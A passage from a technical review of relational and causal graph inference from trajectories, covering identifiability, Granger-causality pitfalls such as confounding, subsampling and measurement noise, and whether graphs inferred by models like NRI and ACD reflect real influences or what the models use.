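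A second recording from a different starting state can do the same without noise. In the system of three entities, a recording from (1, 1, 1) rules out the false equation, which predicts that entity 1 will begin to fall when it actually rises. The two recordings together determine all of A. Researchers who can choose starting states freely can tell any two linear systems apart, but often they can't choose. Qiu and colleagues give the example of an influenza infection, which changes the activity of thousands of genes. Nobody can set all those genes to a chosen state beforehand, or return a patient to the same state for a second run.

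*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) works out how much one experiment determines about a linear system. B describes how outside inputs enter the system. The experiment can reach only the "visible subspace".

$$V = \mathrm{span}\{[x_0\;B],\; A[x_0\;B],\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}[x_0\;B]\}$$

If V has k dimensions and the input is varied enough, the data determine the dynamics inside V and leave $n(n-k)$ numbers free. For the motionless pair, n = 2 and k = 1, so the two free numbers are a and b from the first example. Each further experiment rules out the systems that don't fit its data.

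One experiment is more likely to determine a system when more of its entities start away from zero. Among random systems that the inputs alone could not fully excite, one experiment was enough to determine 27% when about a quarter of the entities started away from zero, and 100% when all the entities did. Ulusarslan and colleagues also found that three standard methods recovered the dynamics inside V almost exactly from noise-free data, while a linear neural ODE trained by gradient descent did not.

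Knowing the dynamics inside V doesn't necessarily reveal any edges, however. For the motionless pair, V is the line on which both entities are equal. The data show that nothing moves along this line, which is consistent with an edge in either direction, in both or in neither.

Interventions can make up for missing trajectories. Many large gene-perturbation experiments measure only the steady state, in which random forces keep each entity fluctuating around a constant average. Salehkaleybar (2026), in *One Intervention per Component is Enough*, considers linear systems of this kind:

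$$dx = (-\Lambda x + b)\,dt + \sigma\, dW$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ contains the influences, $b$ is a constant input, and the last term is random forcing that is independent for each entity. With ten entities, there are 120 unknowns, but the averages and covariances give only 65 equations. An intervention that cuts every influence on one entity, except its influence on itself, gives another 65.

If every entity influences every other directly or indirectly, one such intervention is enough to recover all the parameters up to a common scale. The scale remains unknown because doubling every parameter makes the system run twice as fast without changing its averages or covariances. A system that splits into several groups with no feedback between them needs one intervention per group, and a single group must lie upstream of all the others. The proof also needs technical conditions, which Salehkaleybar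 checks numerically but doesn't prove are typical.

### How far this applies to NRI

NRI trains on thousands of recordings, but how much this helps depends on whether the recordings share the same graph. If they do, as in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the linear results carry over fairly directly, because each recording is another experiment on the same system and different initial conditions soon rule out the false graphs.

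In Kipf and colleagues' simulations, each recording has its own graph, so each graph is observed from only one starting state. The other recordings help indirectly by showing how connected entities affect one another, which, in Angulo and colleagues' terms, reduces the uncertainty about the coupling functions. NRI also allows only a few edge types, which resembles restricting interaction strengths to a finite set. A recording may therefore determine an NRI graph even if it doesn't determine an arbitrary interaction matrix.

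Pooling also makes it easier to learn nonlinear interactions. According to work that Casolo and colleagues cite, a trajectory determines the dynamics of a general nonlinear system only if it passes through essentially the whole state space. Five particles in a plane have 20 state variables, and no recording covers a space that large. NRI's message network receives only the eight variables of one pair, and it is trained on every pair in every recording.

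None of this helps when a recording contains no evidence about the graph. If the oscillators are already in step and their natural frequencies are equal, every graph predicts the same motion, however well the decoder has learned the coupling. At best, NRI's encoder then returns the prior probabilities, as it does when the decoder ignores the graph. A method that fits one graph to one recording would instead return a definite but arbitrary graph. In practice, NRI's encoder may also be overconfident.

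A large number of starts is no help either if they all lie in the same invariant subspace. Suppose N entities with two-way connections move towards their neighbours, and their states add up to zero in every recording. Then for every entity j,

$$\sum_{i \in N_j} (x_i - x_j) \;=\; -N x_j \;-\! \sum_{i \notin N_j,\; i \neq j} (x_i - x_j)$$

The left side is the true rule. The right side describes a system in which every entity decays at rate N and only the *unconnected* pairs interact, by pushing each other apart. NRI's decoder can represent both rules, and both predict every recording perfectly, whatever its graph. This situation would arise if researchers subtracted the average over all entities from each time step. Under a uniform prior, ACD could then predict perfectly while getting every edge wrong. A prior that favours sparse graphs would select the graph with fewer edges, which is the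 true one if fewer than half of the pairs are connected.

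## When is a predictive edge not a causal one?

The failures in the last section arose because several graphs fitted the same recordings. But recordings can also settle beyond doubt which entities predict which, and still give the wrong answer about causes. The causal reading of ACD's edges depends on the theorem by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf that Löwe and colleagues cite. It applies to structural causal models in which each series depends on earlier values of some of the series and on its own independent noise. In such a model,

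$$i \to j \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad X^j_t \not\perp X^i_{\text{past}} \;\big|\; X^{-i}_{\text{past}} \;\text{ for some } t$$

where $\not\perp$ means "depends statistically on" and $X^{-i}_{\text{past}}$ is the past of every series except i, including j's own. The right side is Granger causality, stated in terms of dependence instead of error variance.

If there is no edge from i to j, the past of the other series contains everything that acts directly on j, so i's past adds nothing to the prediction of j. If there is an edge, i's past improves the prediction unless its effect vanishes or cancels out. The theorem excludes such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independence beyond what the graph implies.

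This kind of model assumes there are no hidden confounders and no effects within a single time step. The theorem also applies to the series on which the causes act, so the recordings must be accurate and frequent enough to capture each step. Real data can violate any of these conditions.

### Hidden confounders

Let U be unrecorded white noise, a fresh random value with variance 1 at every step. It reaches X after one step and Y after two:

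$$X_t = U_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad Y_t = U_{t-2} + e'_t$$

The noise terms $e$ and $e'$ each have variance 0.1. Y's own past doesn't help predict Y, so predicting Y from it leaves an error variance of 1.1. But $X_{t-1}$ contains $U_{t-2}$, the value that reaches Y at time $t$. Knowing $X_{t-1}$ cuts the variance of $U_{t-2}$ from 1 to about 0.09, and the error variance for Y to about 0.19. Y's past doesn't help predict X, so Granger causality gives a single arrow from X to Y, although X has no effect on Y.

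The price of butter predicts the later price of cheese without causing it, because both depend on the price of milk and cheese takes longer to make.

If all the noise is Gaussian, no method can detect the mistake from recordings alone. A system in which X really does drive Y, through

$$Y_t = 0.91\,X_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\eta_t) = 0.19$$

produces data with exactly the same distribution. Non-Gaussian noise leaves more to work with, because what remains of Y after subtracting the best prediction from X can then still depend on X, even though the two are uncorrelated.

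In *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012) base a method called TiMINo on this. It fits a model to each series and tests whether the residuals are independent of the other series. If no model passes, it returns "I do not know". They simulated a hidden cause with the same delays of one and two steps and non-Gaussian noise. Linear Granger causality wrongly found that X drives Y, and also that Y drives X when the hidden cause had a long memory. TiMINo returned "I do not know" in all of these settings. With Gaussian noise and a memoryless hidden cause, all the methods failed, as the equivalence above implies.

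NRI and ACD always return edge probabilities, even for a recording that no graph over the recorded entities can explain. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series* (2020) addresses a narrower problem, finding which of a set of candidate series cause one target series when there may be latent variables, and notes that even this has no overall solution yet.

### ACD with a hidden variable

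Löwe and colleagues tried to have ACD infer the missing variable along with the graph. In one experiment, a hidden temperature scales the forces between the particles. It takes one of three values, $\alpha/2$, $\alpha$ or $2\alpha$, and stays constant throughout each recording. The encoder outputs a range of likely temperatures as well as the edges.

ACD's decoder was the true simulator, so the model had to infer only the graph and the temperature, and a prior confined the temperature to between 0 and $4\alpha$. With this much prior knowledge, ACD inferred better graphs than the same simulator with the temperature fixed at its average. Its temperature estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 8$ the correlation fell to 0.66, and ACD picked the right one of the three values only 35% of the time, barely better than guessing.

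This is a mild form of confounding. The temperature stays constant during a recording, so it can't make one particle's past predict another's future the way U does. This is more like a violation of ACD's assumption that all systems share the same dynamics.

In the other experiment, a harder test, Löwe and colleagues removed one particle from the recordings and had a recurrent network infer its whole path. The rest of the model then treated this path like any other particle's. The model therefore had the information that exactly one particle was missing and that it obeyed the same physics as the others.

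| How the model handles the missing particle | AUROC | Error in its inferred path |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.946 | – |
| Uses the average of the visible particles | 0.951 | 0.0397 |
| Infers its path | 0.979 | 0.0375 |
| Infers its path, trained on the true path | 0.982 | 0.0164 |
| Particle not missing | 0.99 | – |

Inferring the hidden particle's path recovers most of the lost accuracy, and it helps more when that particle pulls more of the visible ones. But the inferred path is hardly more accurate than a simple average of the visible particles' paths, so the improvement in the graph is not evidence that the model has found the hidden particle. Löwe and colleagues say that the predicted edges may still not be the causal ones.

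### Several hidden agents

*Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, from September 2026, hides between one and five agents and keeps five visible. In its method, SIHA, a network first reconstructs the hidden agents' paths from the visible ones. NRI then infers a graph over all the agents, and another network uses this graph to improve the reconstructed paths. These last two steps repeat for five rounds.

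SIHA must be trained on complete recordings that include the agents to be hidden later. This is possible for a robot whose radio may fail in use, but not for a neuron that has never been recorded. The table shows the percentage of edges between visible particles that each approach identified correctly on the springs data. The networks in the last column were trained without the hidden particles' paths and learned only by predicting the visible particles.

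| Hidden particles | NRI on visible particles only | SIHA | Hidden paths never available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 98.2 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 98.9 | 72.1 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 97.2 | 65.7 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 96.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 93.1 | 50.0 |

With one hidden particle, the last column agrees with Löwe and colleagues' finding that a model can compensate for a single missing particle without ever being given its path. With two or more, trying to infer the missing paths gave worse graphs than ignoring them, and with four or five the accuracy was no better than chance. SIHA's success therefore comes from its training data. Its repeated refinement adds little for the visible pairs, since reconstructing the paths once already gives 93.0% accuracy with five hidden particles.

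SIHA's accuracy also depends on assuming the right number of hidden agents. When a model built for two hidden particles was tested on data with three more, it got 77.1% of the visible edges right, about the same as NRI gets when it ignores two hidden particles. One can estimate the number by training a model for each possibility and keeping the one that best predicts the visible agents. This found the right number more than 83% of the time on springs, but only 24.7% of the time with five hidden oscillators.

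### Coarse sampling

A recording can also leave out moments instead of entities, and an indirect influence can then look direct, as with ACD's particles. Suppose A drives B and B drives C. At each step, every entity keeps half of its own value and adds half of the value of the entity before it, plus some noise. If we record only every second step, the weight from A to C is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although the true graph has no such edge. It gets worse as the recordings become sparser:

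| Steps between recordings | Weight of A→B and of B→C | Weight of A→C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The false edge is as strong as the true ones when the data are sampled every third step, and stronger when they are sampled every fourth, so no threshold on edge strength could separate them in either case. This mistake is less serious than the one U causes, because A does influence C through B, but it matters for predicting what would happen if B were blocked.

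*Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) derives how easily a test can detect an influence at each sampling interval. Detectability falls off rapidly at long intervals, but sampling too fast also impairs it. In between, the interval interacts with the delays in the system to produce "black" spots, where detection is poor, and "sweet" spots, where it is good.

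One remedy is to work backwards from the coarse graph. Hyttinen, Plis and Järvisalo (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, search for the fine-scale graphs that could have produced it, and there may be more than one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, treat the skipped values as hidden variables. B's value at a skipped step influences B's next recorded value, so the recorded value can stand in for the skipped one. They show that this method can identify the whole graph without assuming any particular form for the influences.

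### The graph dynamics prior

Pan, Shi and Dokmanić (2023), in *A Graph Dynamics Prior for Relational Inference*, build a remedy into an NRI-style model. If a linear system follows $dx/dt = Mx$ and the recordings are $\delta$ apart, then

$$x(t+\delta) = \big(I + \delta M + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 M^2 + \dots\big)\,x(t)$$

The entries of $M^2$ correspond to paths of two edges, those of $M^3$ to paths of three, and so on. A one-step decoder can represent them only as direct edges. Pan and colleagues' method, GDP, instead lets the messages travel over a polynomial of the graph A:

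$$g_\theta(A) = \theta_0 I + \theta_1 A + \theta_2 A^2 + \dots$$

When the chain is recorded at every second step, the two true edges are enough to reproduce all the weights in the table. The polynomial does so with coefficients 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and its $A^2$ term gives the weight from A to C.

But the polynomial could equally well set $\theta_1$ to 1, the other coefficients to 0, and put the false edge in A. GDP therefore also trains an ordinary one-step decoder with the same A and adds the two decoders' errors together. The polynomial helps mainly by increasing the prediction error that a wrong edge causes. In a one-step decoder, a false edge into B affects only the prediction for B, while in the polynomial the error spreads along every path leading from B. In a test on 50 oscillators, Pan and colleagues trained the one-step decoder alone until its AUROC stopped improving. When they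 added the polynomial, the AUROC rose sharply within one pass through the data.

The table gives AUROC for systems of 50 entities, with a version of NRI that fits one graph and has no encoder.

| System | Sampling interval | NRI | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation | 1 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| | 4 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Springs, graph with hubs | 20 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | 40 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Chaotic (Rössler) oscillators | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
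| | 4 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Kuramoto oscillators | 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| | 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Some of GDP's largest gains are at the shortest interval, so much of its advantage seems to come from easier training rather than from correcting for skipped steps. On the chaotic oscillators, it barely beats chance at the longer interval. Pan and colleagues say that GDP works when the coarse graph still closely resembles the true one, which is no longer the case in the chain once only about every third step is recorded. They also assume that every entity is recorded, and they support the method with heuristics and experiments rather than a full theory.

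### Effects within one time step

Recording the chain at every second step also makes B and C look as if they affect each other instantly. A random push on B at a skipped step reaches C by the next recording, so the unpredictable parts of B and C are correlated.

Granger causality can't correctly identify effects that occur within a single time step. Suppose X is white noise and Y equals X plus some noise at the same step. X's past doesn't help predict Y, so the test finds no edge, even though X influences Y. If present values were added to the predictors, the test would find edges in both directions, because Y's present value also predicts X.

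TiMINo allows effects within a time step and uses the shape of the relationship to find their direction. If Y is a nonlinear function of X plus independent noise, then in most cases no model of the same form fits from Y to X. Peters and colleagues prove that the graph is identifiable when the functions come from a suitably restricted class. They also prove it is identifiable, even for linear Gaussian systems, if every series depends on its own past, the data are faithful to the graph and the summary graph has no cycles. This second result doesn't cover NRI's standard test systems, because a two-way spring is a cycle. The practical algorithm also assumes there is no feedback between series.

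### Measurement error

Errors in the recording can do more than blur the graph. Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007), in *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, simulate a driver D and a follower F:

$$D_t = 0.9\,D_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad F_t = 0.4\,F_{t-1} + 0.6\,D_{t-1} + \varepsilon'_t$$

They then add measurement errors to both series. The errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 for D, slightly more than D's own, and 0.2 for F. Granger causality now gives the wrong direction, with F appearing to drive D and D not appearing to drive F.

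This happens because F responds to D and is recorded accurately, so F's past contains information about D's true value that D's own noisy record lacks. Nalatore and colleagues prove for this kind of system that only errors on the driver can create a false edge, though errors on either series can hide the true one. A good sensor on one entity and a bad one on another can therefore be enough to produce a false edge. NRI's basic decoder may be especially prone to this error because it uses only the current recorded state and can't average out the noise over time.

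Their remedy alternates between estimating the true states from noisy observations and refitting the model to those estimates. In their simulations, it restores the correct direction. Patriota, Sato and Blas Achic (2009), in *Vector Autoregressive Models With Measurement Errors for Testing Granger Causality*, correct the test directly and get close to the intended false-positive rate, but they need to know the error variance in advance.

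Another check is to run the test on the time-reversed recording too and accept an arrow only if the difference between the two results supports it. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) applied this check to pairs of signals with no causal connection. Standard Granger causality found false influences whenever the signals were noisy or mixed together. The time-reversed version avoided these errors, but a hidden common cause could still make its result wrong.

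### Shared goals and anticipation

Agents with plans violate the theorem's conditions in ways that particles do not. Two basketball defenders who run back to protect the basket move alike because they share a goal that isn't in the tracking data. If one reacts sooner, his path predicts the other's, just as X predicts Y in the example with U.

When one agent anticipates another, a predictive edge can point in the opposite direction to the causal influence. Suppose an attacker decides to cut left, and a defender notices this from his eyes and moves first. The data contain positions but not decisions or glances, so the defender's movement predicts the attacker's. The predictive edge therefore runs from defender to attacker, although the attacker's decision caused both movements.

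When *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* trained NRI on complete motion-capture recordings of walking, the right hand's strongest connections were mainly to joints around the left hand. The paper describes such a link as expected because the arms swing in coordination. But neither hand moves the other, so it would be wrong to read the edge as a direct influence.

Influence can also exist without any gain in prediction. Imagine two rowers who each repeat exactly what the other did on the previous stroke:

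$$X_t = Y_{t-1}, \qquad Y_t = X_{t-1}$$

If two agents X and Y each copy the other's previous state, then $X_t = X_{t-2}$ and $Y_t = Y_{t-2}$. Each agent's own past already predicts it perfectly, so Granger causality finds no edge in either direction, even though each depends entirely on the other. This system violates faithfulness. A little randomness in the copying restores the edges in principle, but the gain in prediction stays small while the influence remains strong. The strength of a predictive edge is therefore a poor measure of how much one agent affects another.

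### What interventions settle

An intervention can separate the two systems that passive recordings could not. In the example with U, the average of $Y_t$ over all the moments when $X_{t-1}$ happens to equal 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_t \mid X_{t-1} = 1] = 0.91$$

If an experimenter sets X to 1, its link to U is broken, and the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_t \mid do(X_{t-1} = 1)] = 0$$

In the rival system, where X drives Y, both averages are 0.91. The experimenter doesn't need to know that U exists. Similarly, telling a defender to move at random would show whether the attacker responds to him, and changing one rower's stroke would immediately change the other's.

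Intervening on one entity doesn't always show whether its influence on another is direct. In the coarsely recorded chain, pushing A changes C, which seems to confirm the false edge from A to C. To show that the influence is indirect, the experimenter also has to hold B still, which stops C from responding to A.

Biologists can intervene on genes by disabling them. *Simulation-free Structure Learning for Stochastic Population Dynamics* (El Rimawi-Fine, Stecklov and colleagues, 2025) combines such knockout experiments with ordinary observations. Measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so the data are snapshots of different cells at different times rather than the trajectories NRI needs. The paper's method, StructureFlow, pairs similar cells from successive snapshots and learns how each gene's rate of change depends on the others. As in Tank and colleagues' method, the first layer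 of weights encodes the graph, and a similar penalty keeps it sparse.

The observations and all the knockouts share these weights. For cells in which gene c is disabled, StructureFlow multiplies the weights by a mask:

$$M^{(c)}_{ji} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = c \text{ and } j \neq c \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here i is the source of an influence and j its target, so the mask cuts every edge from gene c to another gene. The do-operator instead cuts the edges *into* a variable, but because the first layer is linear, removing c's outgoing weights has the same effect on the other genes as setting its activity to zero. A single graph therefore has to fit both the cells' normal development and their development with each gene disabled, which rules out graphs that fit only the normal data.

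El Rimawi-Fine and colleagues tested StructureFlow on six simulated gene systems, with and without knockouts, and it was consistently among the best methods at recovering the graph. On a cyclical system and a long chain, its average precision was about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for a method that assumes linear dynamics.

The StructureFlow paper warns that its graph recovers causal structure only under certain assumptions. One is that a knockout removes one gene completely and directly affects no other gene. If disabling one gene also damages its neighbour, the model will attribute the neighbour's effects to the wrong gene.

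## Does the inferred graph show what the learned model uses?

Kipf and colleagues show a prediction in which a charged particle moves away when the true forces would have attracted it. They use it to illustrate how little a wrong edge between distant particles matters. The edge behind this prediction is physically wrong, but it correctly explains why the model made the prediction.

A reported graph is faithful to the model if the model's predictions depend on the entities in the way the edges indicate. It is true of the world if its edges match the real interaction graph. In the earlier example where the states always add up to zero, a graph could be perfectly faithful even if every edge were false. A high score against a known graph is no evidence that the graph explains the model. The encoder that Kipf and colleagues trained on true graphs labels 95% of charged pairs correctly, but its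 graphs would have no bearing on the predictions if someone attached it to a decoder that assumes constant velocity.

### What a missing edge rules out

ACD sends a zero message wherever there is no edge, so for a fixed graph, an entity's current state cannot affect the next prediction for any entity it has no edge to. NRI's 2018 models of springs, charges and basketball did not guarantee this. They had no reserved "no edge" type, so even a pair labelled "no spring" could exchange messages.

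The guarantee covers a single step. If particle 1 sends messages to particle 2 and particle 2 sends them to particle 3, a change in particle 1 reaches the prediction for particle 3 after two steps. Such indirect paths are usual in the five-particle spring simulations. Two particles with no spring between them have a 58% chance of sharing a neighbour, and 728 of the 1,024 possible spring graphs connect all five particles directly or indirectly. The longest chain among five particles has four links, and both NRI and ACD train their decoders on ten-step predictions, so one particle can usually influence another within that horizon even without an edge between them.

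If the decoder has memory, the guarantee fails even for one-step predictions. In NRI's recurrent decoder, messages pass between hidden vectors that summarise each entity's past. Particle 2's hidden vector picks up information about particle 1 and passes it to particle 3. The prediction for particle 3 can then depend on where particle 1 was two steps before the latest recorded state, even with the recorded paths of particles 2 and 3 held fixed. By ACD's definition, particle 1 then Granger-causes particle 3, although the graph has no edge between them. Löwe and colleagues used a decoder without memory in their main experiments but suggest a recurrent one as an extension. Kipf and colleagues used a recurrent decoder for walking and basketball.

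The blended edge types that the decoder receives during training also let part of a message pass between pairs that are probably unconnected. For a pair with an 88% probability of "no edge", about 2% of the spring message still gets through in the median draw. Sampling discrete types at test time prevents this, but the sampled graph can differ from the one a reader would get by choosing the more likely type for each edge. If that type has an 88% probability for each of 20 edges, a random sample matches the reader's graph only about 8% of the time.

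The encoder opens another route, because it reads every entity's trajectory before it picks the edges. Let $x'$ be the recording x with a different path for particle 1. There are two ways to measure what this change does:

$$\text{graph held fixed:}\;\; f_\theta(x',\, f_\phi(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{encoder run again:}\;\; f_\theta(x',\, f_\phi(x'))$$

ACD's guarantee covers only the first. Among five particles, 12 of the 20 possible edges don't involve particle 1, but its trajectory could change any of those 12, and so the graph that the other four use, even if particle 1 has no edges. On the walking data, Kipf and colleagues run the encoder again at every time step, and the graph changes with the phase of the stride. A joint with no outgoing edges could still affect every prediction by changing which edges the encoder infers.

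An edge in the inferred graph guarantees even less about what the model uses, since the message sent along it may be constant or tiny, or may have almost no effect on the receiver's update.

### What the 2018 graphs support

For charged particles, NRI's graph only labels each pair as attracting or repelling, and about 82% of the labels were correct. The table gives the mean squared error of three decoders, in thousandths. The all-pairs decoder receives neither the labels nor the charges.

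| Steps ahead | All pairs, no labels | Inferred graph | True graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.21 | 3.03 |
| 20 | 9.24 | 7.06 | 5.71 |

When predicting twenty steps ahead, the inferred graph gives about 62% of the improvement over the all-pairs version that the true graph gives. A decoder that ignored the labels should do no better than the all-pairs version, so this is good evidence that NRI's decoder uses them. This evidence is about the labels as a whole, and any single label, especially one for a distant pair, may still be wrong, unused or both.

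The walking data come from 31 points tracked on one person's body. In the model with four edge types, one type mostly connected a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. It favoured the left or right hand depending on the moment in the stride. Kipf and colleagues also tried using the skeleton as the graph and were surprised to find it "quite suboptimal" for prediction.

The skeleton is much closer to the mechanics of the body, since bones physically connect the joints. It may predict poorly because the decoder passes messages across one edge per step, so information about one hand takes many steps to reach the other. A direct edge carries it in one step, and in a steady walk the position of one hand is a good clue to the phase of the whole stride. The learned graph is therefore evidence that hand positions help this model predict this person's walk, but not that one hand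 moves the other.

Even the claim about the model needs some caution. Versions with two and four edge types made almost identical predictions, so prediction accuracy could not have distinguished between their graphs. Yet the two-type version had about the capacity of a fully connected graph, while the four-type version had a prior that favoured sparse graphs.

The basketball experiment used four-second clips of the pick and roll, a play in which an attacker blocks a defender to free the teammate with the ball. The five entities in each clip are the ball, its handler, the blocking player and the two defenders. One edge type mostly connected the ball and its handler to everyone else, and the other mostly connected the remaining three players to one another. This fits the play well, but both edge types send messages, so those three players may still affect the ball handler.

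The distinction may not affect the predictions. Since the model predicted no better than the all-pairs version, its two message networks could have learned nearly the same function. The graph is still evidence that the encoder sorts pairs by whether they involve the ball or its handler. Swapping the two types in the decoder and measuring how much the predicted paths change would show whether the decoder depends on this sorting.

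### Attention weights

Many models that predict the movements of pedestrians or cars have no explicit graph, and people often treat their attention weights as a graph. An attention layer updates entity j with a weighted sum $\sum_i a_{ij} v_i$, where $v_i$ is a vector computed from entity i and the weights are positive and add up to 1. A large weight doesn't imply a large contribution, because the contribution also depends on the length of $v_i$. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5.

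Attention weights also never reach exactly zero, and they must add up to one even when nothing influences the entity. Attention therefore has no equivalent of ACD's missing edge. Explicit graphs have no such advantage for edges that are present, since an edge inferred with high confidence can carry as little information as a vector with a large attention weight.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026), a study of traffic prediction, cites evidence that the problem is common. Attention weights often don't correlate with other measures of a feature's importance, and some gradient-based saliency maps don't depend on the model's parameters. The study concludes that it is better to remove road users from the input and measure the effect.

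### Do trajectory predictors use the neighbours?

Removing one neighbour at a time can mislead. Suppose two pedestrians block a car's path, and the model's error is 4 metres with neither of them in the input but 1 metre with either or both. Removing one pedestrian changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over every set of other neighbours that might be present:

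$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all n neighbours and $v(S)$ is the model's error when only the neighbours in S are present. Each pedestrian gets −1.5 metres, half of the total reduction.

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, applied a version of this to several leading predictors by cutting the edges between the target and its neighbours. On three standard datasets of pedestrians and traffic, the most influential neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as a random agent copied in from another time or scene. On basketball data, the same kinds of model did use the neighbours, and real players contributed far more than random ones.

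The table combines their results with those of Jost and colleagues, who tested newer models. It gives the distance between the true path and the best of several predicted paths. The units differ between datasets, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Model and data | All neighbours | Only those that help | No neighbours | Increase without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, pedestrians | 0.30 | – | 0.31 | 3% |
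| Trajectron++, traffic (nuScenes) | 0.49 | – | 0.49 | 0% |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 | – | 6.62 | 36% |
| QEANet, traffic (nuScenes) | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 6% |
| MTR, traffic (Waymo) | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 28% |

Newer traffic models evidently do use neighbouring agents, at least on the Waymo data. Jost and colleagues instead emphasise that many neighbours make predictions worse and nearly cancel the benefit of the helpful ones. That holds for QEANet but hardly for MTR, where dropping the unhelpful neighbours gains only 0.005. The gain is also somewhat overstated, because they used the true future path to decide which neighbours help, and some would seem to help by luck.

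Their most important finding for anyone reading a graph concerns retraining. A single trained QEANet model was consistent about which neighbours improved its predictions. But when Jost and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points, the copies agreed on the helpful neighbours about as often as chance. An attribution can thus be an accurate description of one model and fail to describe another with the same design and data. (They measured whether a neighbour helps or hurts. Two copies could depend on the same car equally strongly and still disagree about that.)

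Makansi and colleagues point out that a small score can't show that a neighbour has no causal influence, because the model may not have learned to use that neighbour. Connecting attribution to the world requires knowing which neighbours really matter. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked people to mark every road user that affects a self-driving car's behaviour in scenes from the Waymo data. Five people labelled each scene, and on average only 13% of road users were marked by at least one of them.

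The models respond more to road users that people consider relevant than to the others. Removing equal numbers of each, which makes the comparison fairer, changed the models' errors by an average of 0.145 metres for the relevant road users and 0.051 metres for the irrelevant ones. The models still respond to the irrelevant ones, though. Removing all of them should not change the car's path, but it changed the errors by 25% to 38% on average, counting both improvements and deteriorations.

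Human labels have gaps, too. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that labellers overlook indirect influence, and that several agents who are irrelevant one by one may matter as a group, like the two pedestrians. They used a crowd simulator instead, ran each scene with and without a given neighbour, and compared the real change in the target's path with the change in the model's prediction:

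$$\text{error for neighbour } i = \Big|\; \lVert \hat y - \hat y_{-i} \rVert - \lVert y - y_{-i} \rVert \;\Big|$$

Here y is the target's simulated path, $\hat y$ is the predicted path, and the subscript −i means that neighbour i is absent. Across six models, the average error was 0.02 to 0.05 for neighbours with no real influence and 0.33 to 0.72 for those with direct influence. It was slightly higher for neighbours who influenced the target only through someone else. The models tended to underestimate influence. Rahimi and colleagues take the low error for irrelevant neighbours as a sign of partial robustness. But a model that ignored every neighbour would also have zero error on the irrelevant ones, so the errors for influential neighbours are more informative.

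### Removing and replacing edges

In a model with an explicit graph, one can test the edges directly. For a removal test, set one edge to "no edge", leave the trajectories and the other edges as they are, and measure how far the prediction moves:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big\lVert f_\theta(x, z) - f_\theta(x, z_{ij \to \text{none}}) \big\rVert$$

This measures the change in the prediction, whereas many attribution studies measure the change in its error. The difference matters for fidelity. In tests by Roelofs and colleagues, removing the relevant road users reduced the error in 42.7% of scenes, but this doesn't show that the model wasn't using them. Increases and decreases in error also cancel out in an average. For one model, removing the irrelevant road users raised the average error by only 0.019 metres, although the typical change in a scene was 0.141 metres.

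Two common scores test a whole set of edges at once. Fidelity+ measures how much the output changes when the explanatory edges are removed, and Fidelity− measures how much it changes when only those edges are kept. A graph that contains every edge the model could use gets a perfect Fidelity− score, even if many of its edges are superfluous. Removing edges can also give the decoder a graph unlike any in its training data.

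Removing an edge from NRI's charged-particle model gives the decoder an extremely unfamiliar input. Every pair in the training data either attracts or repels, so a decoder that receives a pair with no relation may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to that edge. Roelofs and colleagues raise the same concern about nearly empty roads. They found that models trained with some road users randomly dropped were less sensitive to removals.

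Replacing edges instead of removing them keeps the decoder's input closer to its training data. A researcher can change an edge from "attracts" to "repels", or give the decoder the graph inferred from another recording. Löwe and colleagues note that because ACD keeps the graph separate from the dynamics model, the inferred graph can also be swapped for the true graph or a hypothetical one. If the predictions barely change when the decoder receives an unrelated graph, the decoder barely uses the graph.

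Another test keeps the edge but replaces the sender, for instance by giving the message network the state of a particle from another recording. This can expose an edge that passes the removal test for the wrong reason. Suppose the message from particle 1 to particle 3 is always (0.2, 0). Removing the edge shifts the prediction for particle 3, so the edge seems to matter. But replacing particle 1 with any other particle changes nothing, because the message doesn't depend on the sender. The removal test could also mislead for the graphs in which Webb and colleagues found a compressed copy of the trajectory. The decoder uses the edge types in those graphs as a code, so removing an edge could wreck the prediction even though the edge doesn't represent an influence of one particle on another.

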